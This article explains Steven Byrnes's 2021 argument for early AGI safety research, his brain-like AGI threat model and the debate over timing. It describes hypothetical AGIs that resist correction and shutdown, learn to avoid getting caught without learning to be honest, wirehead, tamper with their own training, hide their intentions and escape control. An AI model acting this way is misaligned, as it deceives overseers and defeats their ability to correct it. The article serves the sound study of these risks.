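# Steven Byrnes's case for AGI safety research far in advance

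## What did Byrnes argue in 2021?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published the short post "A case for AGI safety research far in advance" on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 March 2021. The forum is a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their time and money. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do by itself whatever capable people can do. Nobody had built one at the time. Byrnes argued that technical work on making AGI safe should start immediately, even if AGI were a century away.

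Byrnes is a physicist by training, with a doctorate from Berkeley. According to his page *Who am I?*, he spent six years at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, where his work included atomic clocks, satellites and navigation algorithms. He turned to AGI safety research in March 2021, the month he published the post, at first on grants and now at Astera, a nonprofit research institute. He approaches the subject mostly through neuroscience.

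The post is only about 150 words long and directs readers to the essay that contains the argument, *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). Byrnes had published it the day before on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety. In this field, a threat model is a specific account of how a dangerous AI might come to exist and what would then go wrong. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had been asking colleagues for such accounts, and Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, had asked for a picture of the risk that was grounded in reality. Byrnes admired Richard Ngo's recent answer, *AGI Safety From First Principles*, but wanted something more specific, so he picked one AGI design and described how it could be developed and then lead to catastrophe.

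### The design he assumed

Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean AI that can work things out and get things done as capable humans and human societies can, without human help. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from January 2026, he gave the example of an AI writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all on its own. He does not count today's large language models, which learn first by predicting text, because he thinks they fall far short of that.

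Byrnes worries in particular about what he calls brain-like AGI, a future system that uses the main learning and decision-making principles of the human brain, whether engineers copy them from neuroscience or reinvent them in machine learning. Neuron-by-neuron brain simulations and language models do not qualify. He was not yet using the name in March 2021, when he wrote of the brain's "neocortex subsystem". By May 2022, when he announced the end of a fifteen-part series in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he was using "brain-like AGI" and expected its safety-relevant features to resemble those of model-based reinforcement learning, a known family of methods. He had assumed the same family in 2021, so the later name fits the earlier design.

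In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. A model-based system also predicts what its possible actions would lead to and uses those predictions to plan. Byrnes drew his AGI as four connected boxes, three of which learn. The world-model predicts what would happen, the planner comes up with possible actions and lines of thought, and the value function estimates how good a predicted outcome is. Programmers write the fourth, the reward function, which issues the reward.

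Byrnes assumed that the reward would train the value function by some generalization of temporal-difference learning. In its textbook form that rule works on the situation the system has just left, whose estimated value is V(old):

V(old) ← V(old) + α × [r + γ × V(new) − V(old)]

Here r is the reward just received, V(new) is the estimated value of the system's current situation, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of each update. The bracket measures how much better or worse things turned out than V(old) predicted, and the estimate goes up if they turned out better. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the reward to the steps that lead to it.

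Byrnes gave the example of putting on his shoes to go to the candy store in the comments under *My AGI Threat Model*. The reward comes from eating the candy, not from the shoes, but putting them on still has value because he can picture himself eating candy ten minutes later. After enough trips, putting on the shoes has value by habit, even if he doesn't picture the candy.

Byrnes's original text warned that the value function would differ from the reward function, but a commenter objected that it should. If the reward is for being high up, for example, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because you will soon be at the bottom. The value function should correctly predict the total reward to come. Byrnes agreed and changed the wording to compare the value function with the sum of rewards.

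The two functions also differ in their inputs, which matters more for safety. The reward function takes input from whatever the programmers connect to it, such as a button, a camera feed or a checker for mathematics answers, while the value function takes concepts from the world-model. A person can like football, or the idea that the universe is infinite, because those concepts are in their head, even though no pain detector or taste bud responds to infinity. As an AGI learned more about the world, it would likewise come to value things that the programmers' code could not assess.

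Byrnes also thought an AGI would have to keep learning while in use (online learning). It must be able to pick up a new idea in conversation and refer back to it from then on. If the idea is "try differentiating both sides of the equation", it has to learn from experience when that helps, which means updating the value it assigns to the idea. And if it is trying to invent a better microscope and realizes that a smaller laser would make this possible, it has to start valuing "invent a smaller laser" too. By default, he pictured a single very long run, starting from random settings and continuing until the system had learned common sense from scratch. The same commenter found this implausible as a forecast. The field was moving towards doing all training beforehand, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had persuaded many people that a system with enough varied training would learn how to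 learn. Byrnes acknowledged that many reasonable people held that view, but he did not change his own.

He expected this design because it extends systems that already existed, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, and because he believes the human brain works in roughly this way. In his view, such a system clearly has goals, because its designers have built it to make plans and to choose those that its value function scores highly.

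### Capable learners, crude rewards

Byrnes judged that orders of magnitude more researchers were working on the three learning parts than on the question of what reward function would keep a very powerful system under human control. He saw no sign of that changing by default. He therefore expected that when the learning parts were good enough for AGI, most researchers would still be using a very simple reward function, such as a reward for correct answers to a set of mathematics problems. He did expect work to continue on reward design that improves performance, such as a built-in bonus for exploring new things.

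Byrnes accepted that an AI with such crude goals would be no use in robots or consumer products. He thought work on it would continue anyway, because it would still be useful for publishing impressive papers, winning funding and improving the learning algorithms. Sooner or later researchers would turn to the reward function, and he expected most of them to proceed by trial and error. Some would reward the system when a human approved of its text. Others would try rewards that look unsafe even on the surface, such as one given whenever the researcher's bank balance goes up.

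This is a guess about incentives, and Byrnes offered no count of researchers to support it, but he still holds it. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, from July 2026, he wrote that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would lead to good outcomes if a system ruthlessly maximized it, and that many researchers have not noticed the problem. He added that the claim does not apply to today's language models, because they mostly choose their actions in another way.

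### Six assumptions

The rest of the 2021 essay is about what happens once such systems exist. Byrnes assumed a slow takeoff, in which AI grows more powerful gradually, because he thought a sudden jump would only make matters worse. He described a particularly bad case that he still found plausible in all respects, and listed its six assumptions.

Assumption 1 is that the AGI's value function will at least sometimes conflict with human values in a way that leads the system to resist correction. The reward function may fail to capture what the programmers want, and the value function may also depart from the reward function. Byrnes gave the example of a programmer who cares a great deal about climate change and wants an AGI to do what he wants. If all goes well, the AGI works on climate change because the programmer wants it to. If the training goes slightly wrong, it may pursue a solution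 as an end in itself, and the programmer would become an obstacle if he changed his mind. Under instrumental convergence, an AGI with almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goals intact. Byrnes argued that most possible values would lead to resistance to correction, since most things one can name could in principle be multiplied or made more secure without limit. This is an intuition about the range of possible goals and falls well short of a proof. In January 2026 he specified that the danger comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead or longer.

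The second half of the assumption is that the fault will be hard to repair. Byrnes thought researchers might be able to reproduce an AGI's misbehavior at will and still not know what to change. In July 2026 he addressed the objection that programmers correct reinforcement learners all the time. His example was a program that a graduate student had produced with an evolutionary algorithm to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program began requesting moves so far away that its opponents crashed, and it won by default. A programmer can patch that trick and the next one, but the program's aim is still to win by any means. Patches are enough only because the program can do nothing outside the game. For a system that makes plans in the real world, Byrnes thinks the aim itself has to change, and he knows of no method for changing it.

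Under assumption 2, more and more groups become able to train this kind of AGI, and nobody can easily monitor or stop them. Byrnes pointed out that AI researchers tend to publish their code, that better tools and teaching make each new idea easier to use, and that several billion graphics chips were already spread around the world. He also pointed to the thousands of skilled researchers with strong opinions and no oversight, and to secret military laboratories.

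Assumption 3 is that nobody has a widely accepted argument that it is impossible to give this kind of AGI safe values. A proof of impossibility would at least give everyone the same reason to stop. Without one, "wanting to help the human" looks like a possible state for a value function, and there is always another plausible way to try to reach it.

Someone would then have to sort the good proposals from the bad, and assumption 4 is that no easy, low-risk way of doing so exists. Byrnes doubted that a safe test environment was possible even in principle. However much the system learned in the test, it would keep having new thoughts and seeing new opportunities after release, and its values could shift with them. Researchers might have to try a proposal and see what happens. The earlier assumption about online learning matters here, because a system that stopped learning on release would be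 much easier to test.

Assumption 5 is that switching to a safer design won't be possible, either because none exists or because it would take many years and many new insights. Byrnes reasoned that there were no ways to build an AGI in 2021, and that there would probably be exactly one before there were several. This reasoning is fair, but it leaves open how long it would take to find another design.

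Finally, assumption 6 says that even if somebody succeeds in building an aligned AGI, things may still go very badly, up to human extinction, if misaligned AGIs are already improving and copying themselves around the internet. The misaligned AGIs could steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, which an AGI with decent values would not do. They might also have a long head start, and they might keep their existence secret. One commenter expected rival AIs to bargain rather than fight, and put the chance that a single aligned faction would be enough at about 80 percent. Byrnes replied that he had no confidence either way.

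### Accidents, and a plan made beforehand

If all this held, Byrnes expected a series of worsening accidents over some number of years, ending in an irreversible catastrophe. He used "accident" to mean a blunder by the people involved; the AI might be doing exactly what it set out to do. One group would train an AGI that did harm, and other groups would have their own ideas about how to avoid the mistake. Nobody could show that those ideas were hopeless, and nobody could check them without running the experiment, so the other groups would still try.

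His first version spread the accidents over "a decade or two". A commenter thought this was too optimistic, because early systems would be too weak to cause real alarm and later ones would be clever enough to wait until they could win. Byrnes changed the text to "some number of years" and explained that he had never meant to predict twenty years, only to argue that even twenty years of warnings might not be enough. If the commenter is right, the outlook is worse, if anything, because there would be no warnings.

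Byrnes thought that humans, or AGIs with good values, might destroy the misaligned AGIs, but that success would be uncertain at best and less likely the longer it took. He wanted a plan ready before the period began.

Byrnes concluded that people should do urgent, intense research on AGI safety in general. He argued that some of them should work on this architecture in particular and develop good plans for aligning, inspecting, testing and using it. He thought many existing safety ideas already applied to it but did not add up to a workable plan. He also argued that some should study the human brain as a prototype of the algorithm, especially how its reward function updates its value function. He recognized that such work might also help people build the dangerous system, but judged the risk manageable.

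Byrnes argued that the research would be urgent even if AGI were certainly a century away, for two reasons. Some measures get harder as time passes, such as agreeing to give up one line of AI research in favour of a very different one. Others take many years no matter how many people work on them, such as clarifying a field's basic concepts or getting nearly all scientists to agree on a technical question.

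## Why not wait until the algorithms are known?

Researchers working shortly before AGI arrives will know far more about it than anyone does now. They will know which design succeeded, have its code, and be able to run early versions to see what goes wrong. Researchers today have to guess, and may spend years on a design that nobody builds. Byrnes granted that there is a lot of truth in this objection in *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022), the first post of his series on brain-like AGI, which he was still revising in June 2026.

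The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called the problem nearsightedness. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, but that recruiting people or correcting a movement's direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. Both figures are guesses. He had about 25 years in mind, because the median expert in a survey he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He would have left most of the specialist technical work until later in that period, except for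 research that shows whether a risk is real or that gives a new field academic standing.

Critics of early theoretical work can also point to its record. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general intelligence to study, and they mostly did theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit at the forefront of that work, has since conceded that its efforts failed. This record is discouraging for anyone who wants to work ahead of the technology, even though nobody can say what the same people would have achieved by waiting, and a hard problem may defeat late starters too.

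Byrnes gave three reasons for starting before the algorithms are known: early findings about safety can influence which kind of AI people build, nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and wide agreement forms slowly.

### Paths that close

The first of these reasons is based on differential technological development, the principle that people should speed up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose two routes to AGI look equally promising, but safety researchers find that one is much easier to control. If they find this out while both routes are at an early stage, funders and engineers can easily move to the better one. If they find it out twenty years later, when the worse route is almost finished, the better one would have to catch up in a race, which Byrnes considers very difficult. The finding would then be much less useful, however good the later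 researchers are.

Byrnes cites Enrico Fermi, who worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction with control rods before he started building the first reactor. Byrnes thinks that was the right order. The example supports solving the control problem before building the machine, but it only weakly supports starting decades ahead. Chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942. He already understood the physics fairly well when he designed the rods, so a defender of waiting could cite him too.

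The principle is also hard to apply. Most of the ways a piece of research might help safety lie in the future, so researchers can nearly always argue that their own work will do more good than harm. And people who accept the principle may disagree about which technology is safer. For Byrnes, the principle means working out how to give an AGI good motivations before anyone works out the learning algorithm that would make it powerful.

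### How long the work might take

Byrnes explained the second reason with a comparison borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a more advanced alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would start preparing at once, partly because they wouldn't know how much there was to do. Byrnes thinks the same applies to AGI safety, since the problem is unsolved and nobody knows how long a solution will take.

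Byrnes uses plate tectonics as an example of how slowly experts can come to agree. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, from January 2023, Byrnes wrote that in such cases the stubborn holdouts seem to have had to die and make way for the next generation. He saw the same stubbornness in AI, where Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, both prominent researchers, had kept rejecting basic safety arguments for years after hearing what he considers good answers. The AI example will only persuade people who already think Byrnes is right. The geological one is better, but it also gives some support to waiting, because new evidence from the sea floor convinced most geologists within a few years. If AGI safety is similar, a frightening demonstration might change more minds than decades of argument.

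An invented example shows how far these two reasons go. Suppose the research needs 15 years, and agreement on its results takes another 10. Then:

latest start = date of AGI − (15 + 10) years

Work has to begin at least 25 years before AGI, so if AGI were known to be exactly 100 years away, work could begin 75 years from now. Lead time alone therefore does not support Byrnes's 2021 claim that the research would be urgent even if AGI were certainly a century away.

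The claim needs further support. One possibility is deep uncertainty about the 15 years. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the research needs 90 years instead, the total becomes 100, and a field that waits 75 years accepts a one-in-ten risk of starting far too late. That is a large risk to someone who thinks the outcome could be human extinction. The other possibility is that early choices rule out good approaches. Choices made in the next few decades, about methods or hardware for instance, would then have to still constrain engineers a century from now. Some technical standards do last that long, but Byrnes has not shown that AI designs would.

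His practical case is much stronger than his argument about a distant AGI, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Using the same invented figures, if it arrives in less than 25 years, even starting today is too late.

### Leaving it to the endgame

In 2023 Byrnes gave the name "endgame safety" to work that people do only in the last moments before dangerous AGI exists, or afterwards. He thinks some of it is unavoidable. For example, someone should ask what happens if there is a bug in each line of an AGI's source code, or if a cosmic ray flips a bit, and nobody can do that before the code exists. He also expected important larger questions to arise only then. But he disagrees with people who conclude from this that money and effort should move from present research to the endgame.

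Researchers at that point would be in a severe time crunch, because if they didn't deploy their AGI soon, someone less careful probably would. Even a very large budget would not solve this. Clear concepts and wide agreement take years, as Byrnes had argued in 2021, and people would also need time to build and debug any complicated tools that safety turns out to require. A sudden expansion would also bring in people with less knowledge or ability, who would need training from the few who were already trained. Byrnes counts this as a reason to train people now, and here he agrees with Ord, who thought that building up a supply of capable people was among the best things to do early.

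Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the staffing problem with a toy model. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. 180 researchers could finish 900 of them in five years, because that work divides into five-year pieces that can be done in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one researcher 25 years, and hiring more people doesn't shorten them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If something brings AGI two years closer, the four long pieces won't be finished in time, even if it also gets the other 900 person-years done.

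The result depends on the figure of 25 years, which Soares chose for illustration. He had in mind discoveries like general relativity, which took someone years of rethinking basic concepts, and he thought a field might need several such rounds. Ord also listed this effect, which he called serial depth, as a reason to start early, but it was the factor he was least certain about, and the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. Neither had measurements from a comparable scientific problem, so this sequential work could take anywhere from two years to several decades.

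Byrnes's other objection, which goes back to his 2021 essay, does not depend on it. He argues that people can see a failure without knowing how to fix it. Future researchers may think they have stopped an early AGI from deceiving people when they have only taught it not to get caught. Or they may find the real fix but learn that their whole approach is wrong and that they have no time left to start again. In 2024 Byrnes compared the problem to cancer, which is still hard to cure even though doctors have plenty of patients to study and studying them helps. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the solution to be obvious once the system exists, but it doesn't show that research without the system gets any further.

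### Would it help to get there sooner?

Some safety researchers have drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If the most useful work is only possible once people can see what AGI looks like, it may be better to reach that stage early and make it last. Kaj Sotala made this case in 2022 in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*. Sotala had given up working on AI strategy because so much depended on what AGI would look like that one wrong assumption could make a whole paper meaningless.

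Sotala expected AI to progress more slowly in 2022 than it would later, when there would be more computing power and a better understanding of the brain. If people held back then, progress might later come in a sudden spurt, leaving no time to learn from it. He used deep learning as his evidence. Redwood Research, a safety group, could study language models only because they already existed, and it hoped the lessons would apply to more powerful systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, would make up plausible answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly. This gave safety researchers a concrete example of something like deception, and gave ordinary developers a commercial reason to fix it.

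Byrnes replied in the comments that everything depends on whether more capabilities work now would make AI development more gradual. If it only brings AGI closer, the effect is the same as having all the safety researchers hibernate for some years and then go back to work. He doubted that faster chips would make much difference later, because he thought existing chips could already run a superhuman AGI if someone found the right algorithm. Research that improves our understanding of the brain is capabilities research if it helps people find that algorithm.

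Another commenter asked whether it would be better to have ten years to work on the problem, with the right kind of AI in view only for the last two, or six years with it in view throughout. Suppose a year of research with the system in view is worth *k* years without it. The first option is then worth 8 + 2*k* and the second 6*k*, so the shorter period is better if *k* is greater than 2. If Ord's guess of a tenfold difference is right, it is much better. But Byrnes rejects this choice because he thinks that hurrying would produce six years with the system in view for only the last two. That would be worth 4 + 2*k*, which is less than 8 + 2*k* whatever *k* is. The calculation also assumes that years are interchangeable, which they are not if some of the work has to happen in sequence.

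Rohin Shah, whose request for threat models Byrnes had answered in 2021, also saw a possible benefit in moving sooner. He was concerned about overhangs, meaning unused hardware or undiscovered techniques that could let AI leap ahead once somebody found the missing piece. He accepted that moving sooner would leave less time for safety research, but argued that the benefit of a smaller overhang should be weighed against that. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts in December 2022, lists another version among the arguments against slowing down. In this version, safety work is probably best done just before the risky system exists, so developers might get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do it. Byrnes expects stopping to be hardest at that point, when powerful groups all over the world can see that a sprint to AGI is feasible.

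In the first version of the endgame post, the main text argued only against a cruder position, that people should bring the endgame about as soon as possible so they could start working on it. Shah objected in the comments that this mischaracterized the other side. He did not know of anyone who seriously believed it, and he thought that refuting it would mainly make Byrnes's supporters more confident that their opponents were stupid. Byrnes insisted that he had met the crude version many times, but he moved the better version from a footnote into the main text, named Sotala and Shah as people who held it, and said he regretted his snarky tone, and Shah withdrew his downvote.

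Byrnes gives a fairer answer in the revised post. He argues that the case for hurrying relies on guessing which bottleneck people will hit first on the way to AGI, in safety as well as in capabilities, and that such guesses are very difficult. They are, but his own confidence that hardware is no longer a bottleneck is also such a guess. One commenter who strongly agreed with him still thought that alignment research would at some point have stopped making progress if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years. Early work can run out of things to do, sooner for some kinds of work than for others.

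### Adapting as problems appear

Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind who works on both neuroscience and AI, has a more relaxed reason for not preparing in advance. Like Byrnes, he expects powerful AGI to use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex and not to come from large language models, which he compares to airships in the years before aeroplanes overtook them. But George expects AGI to develop gradually. In a podcast interview with Daniel Faggella, he said that if AI causes problems along the way, people will notice them and adapt. He also hopes to keep strong AI as a tool that serves humanity, not a successor to it.

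Byrnes answered him in 2024, first disputing the idea that people solve problems once those problems become obvious and severe. Climate change and the danger of a new pandemic are both obvious and severe, yet neither has been solved. Countries agreed in the 1970s to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union ratified the treaty while secretly continuing an enormous weapons programme. Byrnes admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples. They show that adaptation can fail, which is all he meant them to show, but societies have also brought many dangers under control.

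On the idea of keeping AI a tool, Byrnes asked whether almost all companies would eventually have AGIs as their founders and managers. A person advised by an AGI could build one great business, but someone who left a hundred thousand AGIs to build a hundred thousand businesses would make far more money. Anyone who insisted on understanding every decision would slow the machines down and lose to a less careful competitor. This is economic reasoning about systems that do not exist, but the pressure it describes is familiar from other industries. Laws might limit AGI-run companies, but Byrnes expects companies to get round them by having a human sign the papers.

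The most important part of Byrnes's reply is that there may be little time to adapt. He accepted that present algorithms of George's kind are far from dangerous, but argued that hardly anyone will be paying attention for most of the time it takes them to become so, just as few people follow George's papers now. The period that matters for adaptation starts when the new algorithms outperform language models and everything else, and are causing new problems that everyone can see. It ends when they can escape human control for good. Byrnes thought this period might last a couple of years, or plausibly no time at all.

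Parts of this argument are well supported. New methods often develop in obscurity, and if a new algorithm appeared, its developers would already have the chips, software and trained engineers assembled for other kinds of AI, so they could move faster than the pioneers of deep learning did. Byrnes also estimated that an AGI could go from a random starting point to adult competence in months, not years, but this is conjecture because nobody has written the software. He reasoned that an AGI could read and think faster than a person and that many copies could pool what they learned.

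The short gap is also conjecture, and Byrnes later made the claim bolder. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that getting from a seemingly irrelevant algorithm to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research and development. He acknowledged that this belief was unusual and wildly different from what had happened with language models. *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI advances through language models, has millions of person-years going into the same stretch. Byrnes also conceded that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that was possible many years earlier, though he offered counterexamples, including a new shape of baseball bat.

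A commenter warned Byrnes in 2021 that clever systems would hide their intentions until they could win. By 2024 Byrnes was making the same point, comparing such systems to people planning a coup, who don't usually begin with a feeble attempt. An AGI that planned badly, or that had little to gain from waiting, might reveal its intentions much earlier. Even if George is right about the early systems, the later ones might give no useful warning.

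## What can be studied before the system exists?

Byrnes argues that safety depends mostly on a few broad features of a system: how it gets its rewards, whether it plans ahead, and whether it keeps learning. He thinks the exact learning rule, which nobody has found yet, matters much less. This is his answer to someone who accepts his argument about lead time but objects that the work would be guesswork, because nobody can know what is wrong with an unknown algorithm.

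Byrnes gave an example in his 2024 reply to Dileep George. If you change MuZero's reward function to always return zero, the program will make random moves forever. It won't start looking after the ghosts in Pac-Man. You can predict this without knowing how MuZero's networks work, because all its preferences come from the reward.

His 2021 argument also left many details open. In *My AGI Threat Model* he wrote that it didn't really matter whether the AGI learned in one very long run or in many short ones. By July 2026, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he was applying his warning to every algorithm that chooses actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning, which he called "a giant chunk of your AI textbook". A warning that broad probably covers whatever brain-like AGI people build, but engineers can learn little from it about what to change.

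The broad features are still guesses, though. Rohin Shah, who summarized the 2021 essay for his Alignment Newsletter, disagreed with some details but liked having a concrete account of both the system and the danger. He added that changes to this account could significantly affect which research people should do.

In his short notice of the essay, *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*, Byrnes explained that he had taken safety ideas he already liked and fitted them to the design he found most plausible, rather than working out the dangers from the architecture alone. The problems are therefore less likely to be peculiar to his design, but he also relied less on neuroscience to find them than a reader might suppose.

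### Five ways to learn the wrong values

Byrnes listed five overlapping reasons why the AGI's value function might not match its rewards. One is that rewards are ambiguous, which he illustrated with a single line about lying.

Suppose programmers want an honest AGI, so they try to take away a point whenever it lies. Their code needs some way to detect lies, such as a person who checks the AGI's statements. When the checker catches a lie, the AGI loses a point. The learning algorithm then has to lower the value of some concept in the AGI's world-model, and at least two fit what happened: "I lied" and "they caught me". Later the AGI tells a lie that the checker misses, and the AGI loses no points.

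| What the AGI does | Actual reward | Reward expected if lying is bad | Reward expected if getting caught is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lies and gets caught | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lies and gets away with it | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The idea that getting caught is bad predicts every reward correctly, while the idea that lying is bad predicts a penalty that sometimes doesn't come, so further training will tend to weaken the second idea. If the checker happened to catch every lie during training, both ideas would predict the rewards equally well. An AGI with either value would tell the truth in any test where it expected the checker to notice a lie. The two AGIs would behave differently when their planners found a lie that they expected nobody to notice, and a more capable planner would find more of these lies.

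Better checking helps only while the checker can keep up with the AGI. Byrnes considered using a second AGI as the reward function to inspect the first one's thoughts, but he warned against relying on this until someone worked out how to do the inspection. He also pointed out that liking the reward signal itself is an unwanted value that fits every possible history of rewards. Researchers call the resulting behavior wireheading.

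The algorithm may also give credit to the wrong thing. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with flu. An AGI would similarly have to guess the cause whenever things turned out better or worse than it expected, using whatever it understood at the time. It would not be trying to avoid such mistakes on its programmers' behalf, because this process creates its motives.

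Rewards can also produce conflicting desires. Byrnes likes the idea of both eating candy and staying healthy. When he isn't hungry, he might throw all the candy away, which permanently settles the conflict in favor of health. Programmers might likewise intend an AGI to balance several motives, but end up with an AGI in which one motive has shut out the rest. They could try to reward a single coherent motive, but what looks like one motive to them might correspond to several competing concepts in the AGI's world-model.

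Another problem is that an AGI's concepts change as it learns. An AGI that wants to do what its programmer wants may start with a crude picture of him as a single rational agent. Later it learns that he has contradictory wishes that vary with the situation, and it is no longer clear what its goal refers to. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, comes to believe that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

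Finally, the AGI may interfere with its own training. People do this when they put a phone across the room so that it tempts them less, arranging their future rewards to suit their present goal. An AGI with its own goals would have the same reason to stop new rewards from changing them. A willingness to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility, would solve this, but nobody knows how to instill it. Even if someone knew how, the AGI would have to get through an early period of training without it.

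Byrnes uses human examples because he thinks people run an algorithm of this kind. The examples show that algorithm in use if he is right, but are only analogies otherwise. Either way, they don't show how often an AGI would go wrong. Some also support his claim about detail better than others. The lying problem depends on what the checker can see, regardless of the learning rule. Mistaken credit depends much more on the rule, which was part of Byrnes's research agenda in 2021.

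### Demski's objections

The commenter who persuaded Byrnes to stop comparing the value function directly with the reward function was Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who doubts that reward should be the only kind of feedback an AI gets. Byrnes had argued that the two functions were bound to be misaligned because they take different inputs. Demski replied that nobody should want them to be equal. Reinforcement learning already has an exact standard for a correct value function, which is that it solves the Bellman equation:

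V(s) = max over a of [r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is a possible action, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, with the sum taken over every possible s′. As before, r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. A situation is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what follows, assuming the system takes the best action.

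To put invented numbers on Demski's example of the slide, suppose the reward is 10 at the top and 0 at the bottom, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and anyone at the top is about to slide down and stay down. The correct value of the bottom is 0, so the correct value of the top is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. A platform at the same height, where you can stay forever, gives the same reward, but its correct value is 100, ten times as high, because 100 = 10 + 0.9 × 100.

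This removes one of Byrnes's reasons for expecting misalignment, because a difference between the functions is not enough to establish it. He still had to show that training would fail to find the correct solution. He thought it might sometimes succeed, especially with simple rewards, but not reliably, and he gave his five problems as the reasons.

Demski's standard also changes the diagnosis of the lying example. If the reward function penalizes only the lies that the checker notices, a correct solution to the equation assigns no penalty to unnoticed lies, so the fault lies in the reward function and not in the AGI's learning. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, as opposed to a failure of inner alignment, in which the learned values depart from the reward. Byrnes doubted that this distinction helped much in finding solutions. The approaches he thought most promising, such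 as reading the AGI's concepts or making it corrigible, apply to both kinds of failure.

Demski also argued that an AGI should apply its reward function directly, because having to learn what the reward function will do is likely to cause problems. Byrnes explained that his AGI would judge plans by its current values, which the reward function would occasionally edit. Such a system might come to want the reward signal, but not automatically. Demski found this reasonable but still did not see what evidence would rule out wireheading. He suggested asking for a value function that is sometimes inaccurate but never catastrophically wrong. Byrnes proposed an AGI that does nothing unless some action looks better than doing nothing. It could be badly misaligned in other ways and still be safe if it gave every catastrophic action a negative score. Nobody knew how to build one, but the two had arrived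 at a more exact requirement before the system existed.

Demski also doubted that an AGI would have to keep learning while in use. He thought new architectures could plausibly make this unnecessary, even for breaking a problem into parts. If he is right, the lying problem remains, because it arises in training, but an AGI's values would be much less likely to shift years after release. Another reader thought that repeatedly updating and re-releasing a system would have much the same effect as continuous learning. That may be true over several years, but developers could at least test each version before releasing it.

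### Drives before the cortex

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and the dislike of pain, and serves as the reward function.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, which he revised in January 2026, Byrnes separated the question of how the brain's reinforcement learning works from the question of what its reward function is. Scientists can study the learning with only one reward and one punishment, such as cheese and electric shocks for rats. Byrnes had the impression that neuroscientists had written many thousands of papers on how the learning works and almost none directly on what the reward function is. He considers the reward function much more important for safety, especially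 the drives behind compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness.

He therefore wants researchers to work out these drives, and how to design rewards for an AGI, before anyone works out the detailed algorithm of the cortex. When he rated research programmes by how keen he was on them, he gave five stars out of five to reverse-engineering human social instincts, four to reward design, and minus five to unravelling the brain's learning algorithms. He gave three stars to a secure test environment for an "infant AGI", meaning an AGI whose motives are still forming. The environment would have to be so convenient that careless programmers would use it, but it would not need to contain a superintelligence.

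George has the opposite priority and wants to find out exactly how the cortex's learning algorithm works. Byrnes would like him to solve the motivation problem first, then return to the cortex. In 2024, Byrnes also predicted that the details of the cortex would basically not help with alignment, because the drives that matter are elsewhere in the brain. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that are central to aggression, and others to caring for young.

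Byrnes calls the two questions only "more-or-less" independent. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, you have an innate reaction, and it's different from the one you'd have if the admirer were Fang. But the cortex learned everything it knows about Xiu and Fang from scratch, in patterns that carry no labels, so the innate circuits somehow have to recognize which pattern matters. Explaining how they do this requires knowing something about how the cortex stores what it learns, which is close to the knowledge that Byrnes wants people to put off acquiring.

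Byrnes's own work could still speed up AGI, a risk that he called manageable in a 2021 essay "for various reasons" that he didn't list there. In his 2026 ratings, he took a star off a programme to check his own neuroscience claims, partly because it would come uncomfortably close to the learning algorithms. A reader who admired his work encouraged him by pointing out that researchers who took inspiration from the brain had been the most successful at building capable AI, but that is also a reason to worry. A clear public account of how the brain's parts fit together could help builders even if it leaves out the details. Better drives could help them too, since Byrnes thinks an AGI may need something like curiosity to learn well. His order of research probably reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and nobody has measured how much his writing has helped either safety research or AGI development.

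### What the work has produced

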